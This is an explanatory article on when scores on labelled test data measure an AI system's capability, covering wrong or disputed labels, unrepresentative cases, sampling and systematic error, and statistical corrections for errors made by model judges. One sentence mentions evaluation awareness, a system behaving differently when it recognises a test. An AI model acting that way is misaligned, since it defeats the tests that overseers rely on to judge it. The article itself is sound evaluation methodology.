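# What must hold for labelled test data to measure an AI system: correct labels, representative cases and metrics that track the capability

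## What a score on labelled data assumes

Labelled evaluation is the usual way to find out how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system works. Evaluators collect a set of cases, label each with the answer they believe is correct, run the system on them and score how often its output matches the label, for example 90% of the time. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the modern form of this method to the late 1980s. The US defence research agency DARPA had funded years of research on machine translation and vision that achieved little of what was promised, so it switched to narrow problems, with public data for building a system and unseen data for scoring it. Researchers now score almost every kind of AI system this way, from programs that read handwritten digits to general-purpose language models.

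A score describes how a system did on past cases, but people mostly want it to help them decide whether to rely on the system in future. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović, Tim Miller and Yoav Goldberg, 2021) lists the assumptions this requires. In outline, the test data must accurately represent the source they were drawn from, the world must not change much afterwards, and the score must track the behaviour that people care about.

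### A fraud filter and its test

Suppose a bank wants a filter that stops fraudulent payment messages. The developers set aside 1,000 old messages, and staff mark each one "fraud" or "honest". The marked messages form the test set. Each mark is a recorded label, which the developers treat as correct when they score the filter. The true label is the answer that is actually correct, where there is one. In this example, it depends on whether the sender was trying to steal, whatever the staff wrote down.

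The filter then classifies every message. A grader, here a line of code, checks whether each classification is correct by comparing it with the mark. Finally, a rule called a metric turns the graded outputs into a score. The developers choose accuracy, the share of messages classified correctly. The filter classifies 900 of the 1,000 messages correctly, so it scores 90%.

With language models, the grader is often the hardest part to build. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides graders into code, other models and people. Code can match a string or run software tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bug reports from public Python projects, a repair succeeds if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still pass. An essay or a customer-service conversation may have no stored answer, so a second model judges it against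 a written rubric, and that verdict replaces the label.

For all of these, developers may use the training data however they like, but they must keep the test cases out of training. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. A filter that had stored the 1,000 marks would score 100% but might be unable to classify a new message. Researchers call such exposure to the test cases or their answers "contamination".

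If the developers keep the rule, statistics gives them something solid. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the share of mistakes on the test set, the empirical error, as

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the system, xᵢ a case, yᵢ its label, n the number of cases, and ℓ is in this example 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. For the filter it is 100/1,000, or 10%. The expected error is the same average taken over every case the source could have produced:

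R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

The empirical error is a good estimate of the expected error if the test data are independent of the system, the cases are independent draws from one fixed mix, and there are enough of them. But the X in the second formula ranges only over messages from the same source and period as the 1,000, and the Y is the label that the same staff would have recorded. A bank that knew R(f) exactly would still not know how much fraud the filter will stop next year. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat any larger conclusion as a measurement plus added assumptions. Borrowing an image from the test theorist Michael Kane, they compare the steps of the inference to the spans of a bridge, because the inference can fail if one step fails, even if the others hold.

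### Trust in a stated contract

Jacovi and colleagues consider the same problem from the perspective of the person who relies on the system. In their account, someone trusts an AI system when they believe it will keep to a contract and they are willing to be exposed to the consequences if it does not, so there is no trust where nothing is at risk. They take the idea of a contract from the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant. They insist that the contract be explicit, but it can concern any useful behaviour, such as accuracy, privacy or equal treatment of different groups.

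Their reason is easiest to see in a model that is right half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than a coin toss. If an explanation of its workings reveals which kinds of case it gets right, a user can rely on it for those and ignore it for the rest, even though its accuracy has not changed. Nobody can say whether the model deserves trust without first specifying what it is trusted to do. The contract can more plainly be called a "claim", and "capability" means what the system can do across the cases the claim covers. The bank's claim might be that the filter will stop most fraud over the coming year and rarely delay an honest payment.

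A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is warranted if that capability caused it, so that a change in the capability could change the trust. Trust caused by a handsome interface is unwarranted, even if the model is good and nobody comes to harm. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but a user whose confidence comes from the interface would be just as confident if the model got worse.

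Warranted trust is intrinsic when a user understands a system's reasoning and finds it sound. It is extrinsic when it comes from the system's behaviour, as with trust in a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. Extrinsic trust "is, in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme", so it is warranted only if both the system and the scheme are trustworthy. If a bad filter would also have scored 90% on the bank's test, the bank's trust is unwarranted even if its filter is good, because the filter's ability did not produce the score.

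Jacovi and colleagues name three sources of extrinsic trust. An expert can examine the system and vouch for it, though trust then depends partly on the choice of expert. Data from actual use are the most realistic evidence, but evaluators cannot control which cases turn up, and correct answers may be missing. Test sets come with labels, but their mix of cases usually differs from real use. Jacovi and colleagues also see an advantage in this, because evaluators can choose cases that test one specific contract. For instance, they can compare a model's performance on two large and varied groups of people of different races. That comparison gives evidence about discrimination but very little about anything else.

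### The three assumptions

Using test sets or data from use to validate a system then assumes, largely in the authors' words:

1. that "the data accurately represents the underlying mechanism it comes from", for which they give two examples: a correct label, and a mix of cases that was "representative for the contract" when the evaluators gathered the data;
2. that this mechanism "is negligibly affected by distribution shift over time";
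3. that "the evaluation metrics represent the contract", which they spell out as "a positive result implies the capability to maintain the contract, and the inverse".

They add that the scheme's validity depends on how fully these assumptions hold.

The first assumption requires both correct labels and representative cases, and either can fail without the other. The bank's staff might label all 1,000 messages correctly, but the messages might all come from corporate customers when the filter is meant for private ones. Or the messages might be a proper random sample that a tired clerk labelled badly. The first problem can be fixed only by collecting other messages, and the second only by correcting the labels. A recital of the EU's AI Act covers both requirements. It says that data sets, "including the labels", should be sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible in view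 of the intended purpose. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 10, this applies to the testing data of high-risk systems.

The words "for the contract" also matter. A test set of only rare and cunning frauds is a good guide to how the filter handles such frauds, but not to its overall accuracy.

The third assumption is that systems with the capability score high and systems without it score low. If 80 of the 1,000 messages are fraudulent, and the filter catches 50 of them but holds up 70 honest ones, it makes 100 mistakes and scores 90%. A filter that stopped nothing would score 92%, so a high score doesn't necessarily imply the capability. A system can also score high by using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the recorded labels but doesn't require the ability being tested, such as a phrase that happened to occur in that year's scams.

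A low score does not always mean that the capability is missing. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's writers had foreseen, but the grader marked it as a failure. Misleading scores, whether too high or too low, are problems of construct validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure.

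The paper treats two different demands as one. It says that to show an evaluation scheme is trustworthy is to justify that the test cases match the future cases, "or in other words" to guarantee that only a capable system can pass. But a test set can match the cases of use exactly and still have wrong labels, or be scored with a metric that rewards a filter for doing nothing. The user needs the guarantee, which requires all three assumptions.

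### Four substitutions

With the first assumption split in two, a reported score differs from what the user cares about by four substitutions. First, it uses recorded labels in place of true labels. Second, it uses the test distribution, the mix of cases from which the test set came, in place of the distribution of use, the mix the system handles when people rely on it. Third, it uses the past in place of the future, which is safe only if there is little distribution shift, meaning change in the mix of cases or in the relation between cases and true labels. Fourth, it uses the metric in place of the capability.

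Invented figures for the fraud filter show how the links add up.

| Quantity | Value | What changes from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy on the 1,000 messages | 90% | |
| Accuracy on unlimited messages from the same source, by recorded labels | 89% | chance in the draw of messages disappears |
| The same, by true labels | 91% | recorded labels give way to true ones |
| Accuracy on the messages the bank receives | 86% | test cases give way to cases of use |
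| The same, a year later | 81% | past gives way to future |
| Share of fraud stopped, a year later | 50% | metric gives way to capability |

The bank reads 90% but gets 50%, and the 40-point gap is the sum of the five steps, 1 − 2 + 5 + 5 + 31. The −2 is negative because wrong labels made the filter look slightly worse than it was. Errors of opposite sign can cancel each other and so go unnoticed. The size of each step depends partly on the order in which the steps are taken. The last step can be calculated by subtraction only because the bank's claim comes down to a percentage. A claim such as "this model can reason about law" has no agreed unit, so the gap still exists but can't be expressed as a number.

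Contamination belongs to the second link, because a message the filter has already seen is unlike any it will receive in use. Evaluation awareness also belongs there, because a system that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it would with real users.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), a study of AI systems that did well on benchmarks but disappointed in practice, divides the problem differently. It finds three recurring failures, none of which involves wrong labels. "Proxy displacement" is using a convenient metric without evidence that it measures the thing of interest, which concerns the fourth link. "Temporal collapse" is mistaking short-term or AI-assisted performance for lasting capability. "Distributional concealment" is using averages that hide poor results for some groups.

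### Sampling error and systematic error

The table's first step, from 90% to 89%, differs from the rest because it is sampling error. The 1,000 messages are one of many possible draws, and another thousand would have given a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Evan Miller, 2024) gives the standard error for a share s of correct answers on n independent cases as √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For the filter, this is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 1.9 percentage points. The margin falls to 0.6 points with 10,000 messages and to 0.2 with 100,000.

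The formula is valid only if the cases are independent, and in test sets they often aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions wrong. When Evan Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Fraud messages are grouped too, because they are sent in campaigns. If the bank's messages came from 100 campaigns of ten near-copies each, and the filter got each campaign either entirely right or entirely wrong, the true margin of error would be 5.9 points.

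The right margin of error also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because it includes the uncertainty from which questions were chosen for the test. Some pairs of language models in NIST's data may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

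A score varies by chance with the choice of cases, and when a model does the grading, it also varies with the choice of grader. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge 141 items from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular items another 16.7%. Adding judges reduces both sources of variance, but adding items does not reduce the first. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals therefore contained the right value less often as the test grew. Averaging over more judges does not remove a mistake that they all share, and Messing leaves the judges' correctness to be checked against outside labels.

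The four substitutions produce systematic error, which shifts the score in one direction and does not average out as more data is added. A clerk who mislabels one message in twenty will still do so over a hundred thousand messages. In an example from opinion research, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined a Facebook-based survey with about 250,000 responses a week. The survey's margin of error was tiny, but by May 2021 it overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people gave reliable figures.

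Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, apply the mathematics behind that survey result to image recognition. The average squared error of a test score is

E[ρ²] × ((N − 1)/n) × (1 − n/N) × σ²,

where N is the number of possible cases, n the number in the test set, σ² the variance of correctness across all possible cases, and ρ the correlation between a case's being in the test set and the system's getting it right. A random draw makes ρ differ from zero only by chance. E[ρ²] is then 1/(N − 1), and the error falls as n grows. If evaluators take whatever images are easy to find, and those are also easy to classify, ρ can be larger. The best general ceiling on the squared error is then about σ², with no n in it at all.

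Goldman and Tsotsos conclude from this that there is "little statistical foundation" for testing with withheld images, but the formula does not support so strong a conclusion, because a ceiling describes only the worst case. In their illustration, evaluators need half of all possible images to get within five points, but this assumes a correlation of 0.1. By their own bound, a test set of ordinary size drawn from so large a population cannot have a correlation that high. It does follow that a bigger test set need not be more accurate, and that nobody can estimate ρ from the test set itself. Evaluators have to know how the cases came to be included. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays taken at one hospital in one year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, provided its X-rays change little from year to year. Applying the same score to a hospital across town requires assuming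 that its X-rays are similar to the first hospital's.

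## How wrong or disputed labels distort a score

A wrong label can cause a correct answer to be scored as wrong, or a wrong answer as correct. The effect on the total score depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the system's mistakes tend to match the errors in the labels. It is simplest to calculate when the system's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors.

### Label errors unrelated to the system's errors

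Suppose each case has two possible answers, such as "fraud" and "honest". Let a be the system's true accuracy, e the share of wrong labels, and p the share of outputs that match the labels, which is the reported score. An output matches its label if both are right. It also matches if both are wrong, because with two answers there is only one way to be wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent,

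p = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

With 5% wrong labels, a system that is truly right 95% of the time scores 90.5%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.5. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so 20% wrong labels would shrink it to 3 points. The better system still scores higher on average as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but evaluators need roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many cases to detect its lead. That is 1.2 times as many with 5% wrong labels and 2.8 times as many with 20%.

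In the fraud filter's table, the system scored 91% against the true labels and 89% against the recorded ones. By this formula, that difference would arise if about 2.4% of the labels were wrong. Label errors raise the score of a system that is right less than half the time, because it gets most of the mislabelled cases wrong and those wrong answers are counted as correct.

Many tests have more than two possible answers, so a wrong output need not match a wrong label. If c is the chance that it does, the score becomes

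p = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)ec.

With two possible answers, c is 1. With four options, and mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong options, c is 1/3. If the answer is a number or a short phrase, c is usually close to 0, so the score is close to a(1 − e).

A perfect system scores 1 − e whatever the value of c, so it scores 94% on a test with 6% wrong labels. When a system scores close to that ceiling, most of its recorded failures are correct answers. On 1,000 open questions with 6% wrong labels, a system with a true accuracy of 99% would be marked wrong on about 69, and about 59 of those answers would be correct. A developer who studied those failures to find the system's weaknesses would mostly find errors in the answer key.

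### Systems that repeat the key's mistakes

Independent label errors shrink the differences between systems' scores without changing their order, but label errors that correlate with a system's own mistakes can reverse it. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 60 of them with wrong labels. System A answers 950 items correctly, including all 60 mislabelled ones. System B answers 900 correctly, and on the 60 it gives the same wrong answers as the key. Scored against the key, A gets 890 and B gets 960.

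| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Items truly right | 950 | 900 |
| Matches on the 940 items with correct labels | 890 | 900 |
| Matches on the 60 items with wrong labels | 0 | 60 |
| Recorded score | 890 | 960 |

A system's score rises when it matches a wrong label and falls when it correctly answers a wrongly labelled item. If an audit finds that 6% of labels are wrong, each system's score could be off by as much as 6 percentage points in either direction, and the gap between two systems by as much as 12. For example, if system A is 5 points more accurate than system B, but A answers every mislabelled item correctly and B matches every wrong label, A will score 7 points lower than B. To find the actual distortion, evaluators also need to know how each system answered the mislabelled items.

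A model can gain credit for repeating labelling mistakes even when the test cases are kept out of training. If a bank clerk marks every payment to a certain charity as fraud, the same mistake appears in both the training and test messages, and a filter that learns to repeat it is scored as correct. An answer key written by a language model can have a similar effect, because other models may share its misconceptions.

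Evaluators have two partial checks. First, they can look for scores above the ceiling of 1 − e, which a system can exceed only by matching wrong labels. System B's 960 matches are 20 above the ceiling of 940, so at least 20 of them must be with wrong labels. Second, to find out which of two systems is more accurate, evaluators can recheck only the items on which the systems' answers differ, because items with identical answers add equally to both true accuracies. For A and B, that is at most 150 of the 1,000 items.

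### Mistakes that models share

Correlated errors matter because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

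When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company, architecture and size. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 come from different companies, yet they gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

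These figures may overstate the problem, because people and models alike choose some wrong options more often than others. Errors in the answer key can also inflate the figures, because when a recorded answer is wrong, two models that both give the right one are counted as agreeing in error.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for scoring the others. The score of a model under such a key differs from its true accuracy by

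(share of items that both get wrong in the same way) − (share that the model gets right and the key gets wrong).

A weak model rarely answers correctly where the key model is wrong, so it tends to gain more credit from the key's errors than it loses, and its score goes up. A strong model loses credit whenever it is right and the key is wrong. The researchers found that each key model inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

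As an invented example, suppose the model that supplies the answer key is right on 80 of 100 questions and wrong on 20. A weak model is right on 50, including 5 of those 20, and gives the same wrong answer as the key on 60% of the 15 questions that both models get wrong. It matches the key on 45 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so it scores 54. A strong model is right on 90, including 12 of the 20, and matches the key's wrong answer on 60% of the other 8. It scores 78 + 4.8, or about 83. The measured gap between the two models is therefore about 29 points, although the real gap is 40. If the weak model were a close relative of the key model and gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong, as one pair of Llama models did on Helm, it would score almost 60.

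More recent work finds that models acting as judges share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three inexpensive language models with two "decision models", classifiers that return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. They examined the language models' verdicts on the cases where a decision model was most confidently wrong according to the human labels. For the decision model Jev, 96% of these verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive language models from the same vendors also repeated the mistakes.

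The judges also agreed with one another more than with people on every set of graded ratings. For ratings of assistant replies, average agreement was 0.66 among Jev and the language models and 0.31 between them and the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that noisy human labels could cause this, as could a shared tendency to rate lower than people do. Either way, agreement among several judges is weak evidence that they are right, and a second judge adds little if it fails on the same cases. In the researchers' simulation, sending a decision model's least confident verdicts to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

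### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

If evaluators know how often a grader is wrong, they can correct the average score without correcting individual verdicts. The method comes from medicine, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed in 1978 how to estimate the share of people with a disease from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies their formula to language-model judges, but it works for any grader that marks responses correct or incorrect, including a software test.

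Such a grader has two error rates. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct responses that it accepts. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect responses that it rejects. The responses it marks as correct consist of the correct ones it accepts and the incorrect ones it fails to reject:

p = q₁a + (1 − q₀)(1 − a) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)a + (1 − q₀).

If q₀ and q₁ both equal 1 − e, this is the earlier formula for two classes. Solving for a gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

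a = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers (q₁ = 0.9) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (q₀ = 0.7), so that a system with true accuracy a scores p = 0.6a + 0.3. A system with a true accuracy of 30% scores 48%, because the judge accepts many of its wrong answers. A system with a true accuracy of 80% scores 78%, because the judge rejects slightly more right answers than it accepts wrong ones. The two errors cancel at a true accuracy of 75%. The judge shrinks the gap between the two systems from 50 points to 30. Correcting the second system's score gives (0.78 − 0.3)/0.6, or 80%.

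In practice nobody knows q₀ and q₁ beforehand. Evaluators estimate them from a calibration set, a smaller group of responses that both people and the judge have graded. This adds uncertainty. With n responses graded by the judge alone, and m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect responses in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected score is about

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + a²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

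Suppose the judge grades 1,000 responses from the system that is right 80% of the time, and the calibration set has 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses. The raw score of 78% has a 95% margin of error of 2.6 points, while the corrected score has a margin of 9.4 points. When Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy, the interval around the corrected score contained the true value about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except near the accuracy level where the judge's two kinds of error cancel out.

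How evaluators divide the calibration set between correct and incorrect responses also affects the margin. Lee and colleagues suggest first grading about ten of each to get rough error rates, then choosing the rest to reduce the larger source of uncertainty. In this example, about a third of the 200 should be incorrect responses.

Since the correction needs human labels anyway, evaluators could use those labels to measure the system directly. This would be better in the example, where a random sample of 200 responses graded by people alone would have a margin of 5.5 points. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal improves on the same number of direct human labels only if both exceed about 85%, even if it can grade unlimited responses. At 90%, it improves on them only when the system's true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None of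 the seven judges they tried reached the favourable range on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models' replies is better. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J, which measures how much the judge's verdicts depend on whether a response is correct. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often, in which case the verdicts carry no information about correctness and the formula divides by zero. When J is small, a small mistake in p or in the error rates becomes a large mistake in the corrected score. A one-point error in p becomes a 1.7-point error at J = 0.6 and a 10-point error at J = 0.1.

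### Prediction-powered estimation

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a newer family of methods, avoids the division. It uses the human-graded sample to measure how much the judge overstates or understates the average score, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the remaining responses. If the judge accepts 78% of the human-graded sample and people accept 80%, PPI adds two percentage points to the judge's score on the rest.

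A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

a = h + λ(p − p_cal),

where h is the share of calibration responses that people accepted, p_cal the share that the judge accepted, and p the judge's score on the rest. With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. As a judge gets worse, λ moves towards 0 and the estimate falls back on the human labels, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes more and more erratic.

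Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that PPI++ makes the best possible use of yes-or-no verdicts. In their simulations with q₀ = q₁ = 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

The researchers also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Each pairing had 414 to 494 votes, and the researchers used a tenth of them as the calibration set. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, out of a possible 1, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. An ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 human votes in the calibration set alone would have been about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges' J was only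 0.14 to 0.46, and with judges this weak the best method gained little or nothing from them.

Unlike Rogan–Gladen, PPI also needs a calibration set drawn from the same mix of responses as the test. Suppose evaluators calibrate the judge from the earlier example on an old system that is right 80% of the time. PPI's correction is then to add two points. If they test a new system that is right 30% of the time, the judge gives it 48%, and PPI raises this to 50%. Rogan–Gladen gives 30%, because its correction depends only on the judge's error rates on right answers and on wrong answers. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason, but the recommendation is sound only if those error rates are the same whichever system wrote the answers.

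### Error rates that differ between systems

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested that condition on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The benchmark's answer key let Fiedler compare every estimate with the models' actual accuracy on that key.

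On the biology questions, the judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was the better model by 4.8 points, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Fiedler applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to both models using the error rates measured on Qwen, as evaluators might if they had labels for an existing model but none for its challenger. The corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind.

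When two systems share one set of error rates, the 1 − q₀ terms cancel, and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J, here −12.7/0.38, or about −33. Dividing by a positive number cannot change the gap's sign, so a shared correction never fixes a wrong ranking and makes the wrong lead look larger.

| Method | Gemma's lead in biology (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
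| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels from both models | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but J was only 0.09 for Gemma, so the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the order right but exaggerated the lead. With a judge this poor, none of the methods gave an answer that was both precise and correct.

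In mathematics the judge was more accurate and its error rates were more alike for the two models, with no statistically clear difference in J. Gemma was only 0.3 points ahead, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. In law, Mistral Large overstated the accuracy of both models by about 39 points. It scored Gemma at 72% against a true accuracy of 33%, and Qwen at 70% against a true accuracy of 31%. Because the errors were so similar, the gap between the models came out almost exactly right.

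The set-up may explain part of the judges' poor record, because a model can pick the right option after faulty reasoning, and a judge that rejects the reasoning then counts as mistaken. Judges also do not always favour related models. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, understated the biology score of its relative Gemma 3 by 10 points and overstated Qwen's by 6. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a judge from another company removes the bias, or that one from the same company adds it. Fiedler advises them to measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each system and to report both with the score. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend calibration for every pairing of model and judge.

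### Cases with no single true label

All these corrections treat the human label in the calibration set as the truth. That is reasonable when the question has one right answer, such as whether a payment was fraudulent. It is harder to defend when the question is whether a remark is offensive, because careful people who understand the question can still disagree about the same remark. Researchers call this human label variation. It differs from a label error, which the person who made it would usually want to correct.

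In a table of recorded labels the two look the same. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a way to separate them, based on the models that psychologists use for test scores. They start from a single true label μⱼ for case j and add three sources of error:

- βⱼ, the difficulty of the case, such as a blurred photograph or an ambiguous sentence, which misleads everyone;
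- ρᵢ, the lasting tendencies of annotator i, such as strictness or lack of expertise;
- σᵢⱼₜ, noise on a particular occasion t, such as tiredness.

A fourth term, δᵢⱼ, allows for human label variation by representing how annotator i consistently reads case j. The truth for that annotator is then μⱼ + δᵢⱼ. These quantities raise or lower the probability that a person gives a certain answer, rather than adding up to a label directly.

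Estimating the terms takes more data than most test sets have. Several people must label each case to show its difficulty, and each person must label many cases to show their tendencies. Some must also judge the same case twice to show how much their answers vary by chance. Chew and colleagues found such data in VariErr, a set of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each choice. Two months later, they reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

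The researchers measured error in two ways. When they counted every departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied most between cases, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale, compared with 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between occasions. When they counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, error rates varied much more between annotators (1.19) than between cases (0.05). Ambiguous cases had nine times the odds of an error under the first definition, but lower odds under the second, and people who departed from the consensus on an ambiguous case mostly stood by their answer. The ninefold difference is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous cases.

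Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a shared one. Their third analysis supports that less clearly. It examined which labels each reviewer accepted, to see whether certain pairs of people consistently understood each other. Under their formula, individual truths should make the variance from labellers and pairs much larger than the variance from cases. They found 0.02 for labellers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for cases. The largest figure, 1.16, was for reviewers, some of whom were stricter than others. Strictness may reflect a different idea of what is true, but it need not. The researchers say that a shared rule of thumb could make two people agree consistently, as could shared training. With four annotators from one project, the study is better evidence that all these sources of disagreement exist than that one of them dominates.

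### One label or many

Most test sets settle disagreement by majority vote. Accuracy then measures how often the system gives the annotators' most common answer. If 60% of annotators call a remark offensive, a system that labels it "offensive" gets full credit and one that labels it "not offensive" gets none, even though 40% of annotators would agree with the second label. A system that always matches the majority scores 100%, which few individual annotators could do.

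Human scores against such labels can be low. Rao and Callison-Burch found that raters matched the rounded average of the other raters between 51% and 73% of the time across six sets of ratings. On a set of essays by learners of English, 47% of the recorded labels came from averages exactly halfway between two grades, which the researchers rounded up. A judge that chose the lower grade in those cases would lose points only because the researchers rounded up instead of down.

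There are still good reasons to combine labels. If three annotators each independently mislabel 10% of cases, their majority label is wrong on only 2.8%. Keeping every label separate would treat those mistakes as opinions. Disagreement can also come from differences in knowledge, and a medical test set should not give a layperson's guess the same weight as a specialist's reading. Many systems also have to take one action. A content filter either removes a post or leaves it up, and its operator needs to know how often that decision follows the policy. Chew and colleagues consider a single label defensible when most disagreement comes from difficult cases, and suggest spending money on clearer cases and instructions.

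Combining annotators' labels is hardest to justify when people really are divided. Suppose again that 60% of the population would call a remark offensive. A majority of three randomly chosen annotators will say "offensive" only 65% of the time, so even if the only aim is to find the majority view, about 35% of the labels on such remarks will be wrong. With five annotators, the majority will say "offensive" 68% of the time, and it takes about a hundred to reach 98%. Combining also discards the view of a minority that consistently reads certain remarks differently, so a system can score well while failing those people every time. If evaluators recruit different annotators, a different view may become the majority.

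One alternative is to test whether the system reproduces the distribution of labels. If three of five annotators call a post intolerant, the ideal output is 60%. Another is to report agreed and disputed material separately. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, did both with 300 TikTok posts about a German state election, all of which the platform had removed. Annotators answered five questions about each post. They mostly agreed on whether it was political and whether it concerned Saxony, so the researchers scored models against the majority vote on those two questions. Annotators agreed less on whether a post was intolerant and on two questions about what kind of entertainment it offered. For these three questions, the researchers compared the models' answers over five runs with the distribution of the annotators' answers.

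Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 did about equally well on the questions annotators agreed on. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.95 and 0.76, and the 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.95 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect. They differed widely on intolerance, where the smaller model had a Brier score of 0.17 and the larger one 0.31. The Brier score here is the average squared distance from the share of annotators who said yes, so lower is better. Majority-vote accuracy on the agreed questions alone would not have shown this difference. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models often reflect human disagreement better than large ones. The evidence that size is the cause is mixed, since the largest Qwen model was the best of its family on both entertainment questions.

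The scores should also be compared with a baseline, such as a program that ignores the posts and always answers 50%. Its Brier score could never be above 0.25, because no share of annotators is more than 50 percentage points from 50%. On one of the entertainment questions, all six models scored 0.26 or worse, so even the best of them did no better than this baseline.

Ruiz and colleagues divided their data by question, so a disputed post about politics still counted as agreed. Rao and Callison-Burch divided theirs by item, into unanimous and split cases, so they didn't have to assume that a whole question was clear or unclear. But agreement among two or three people is only weak evidence that others would agree.

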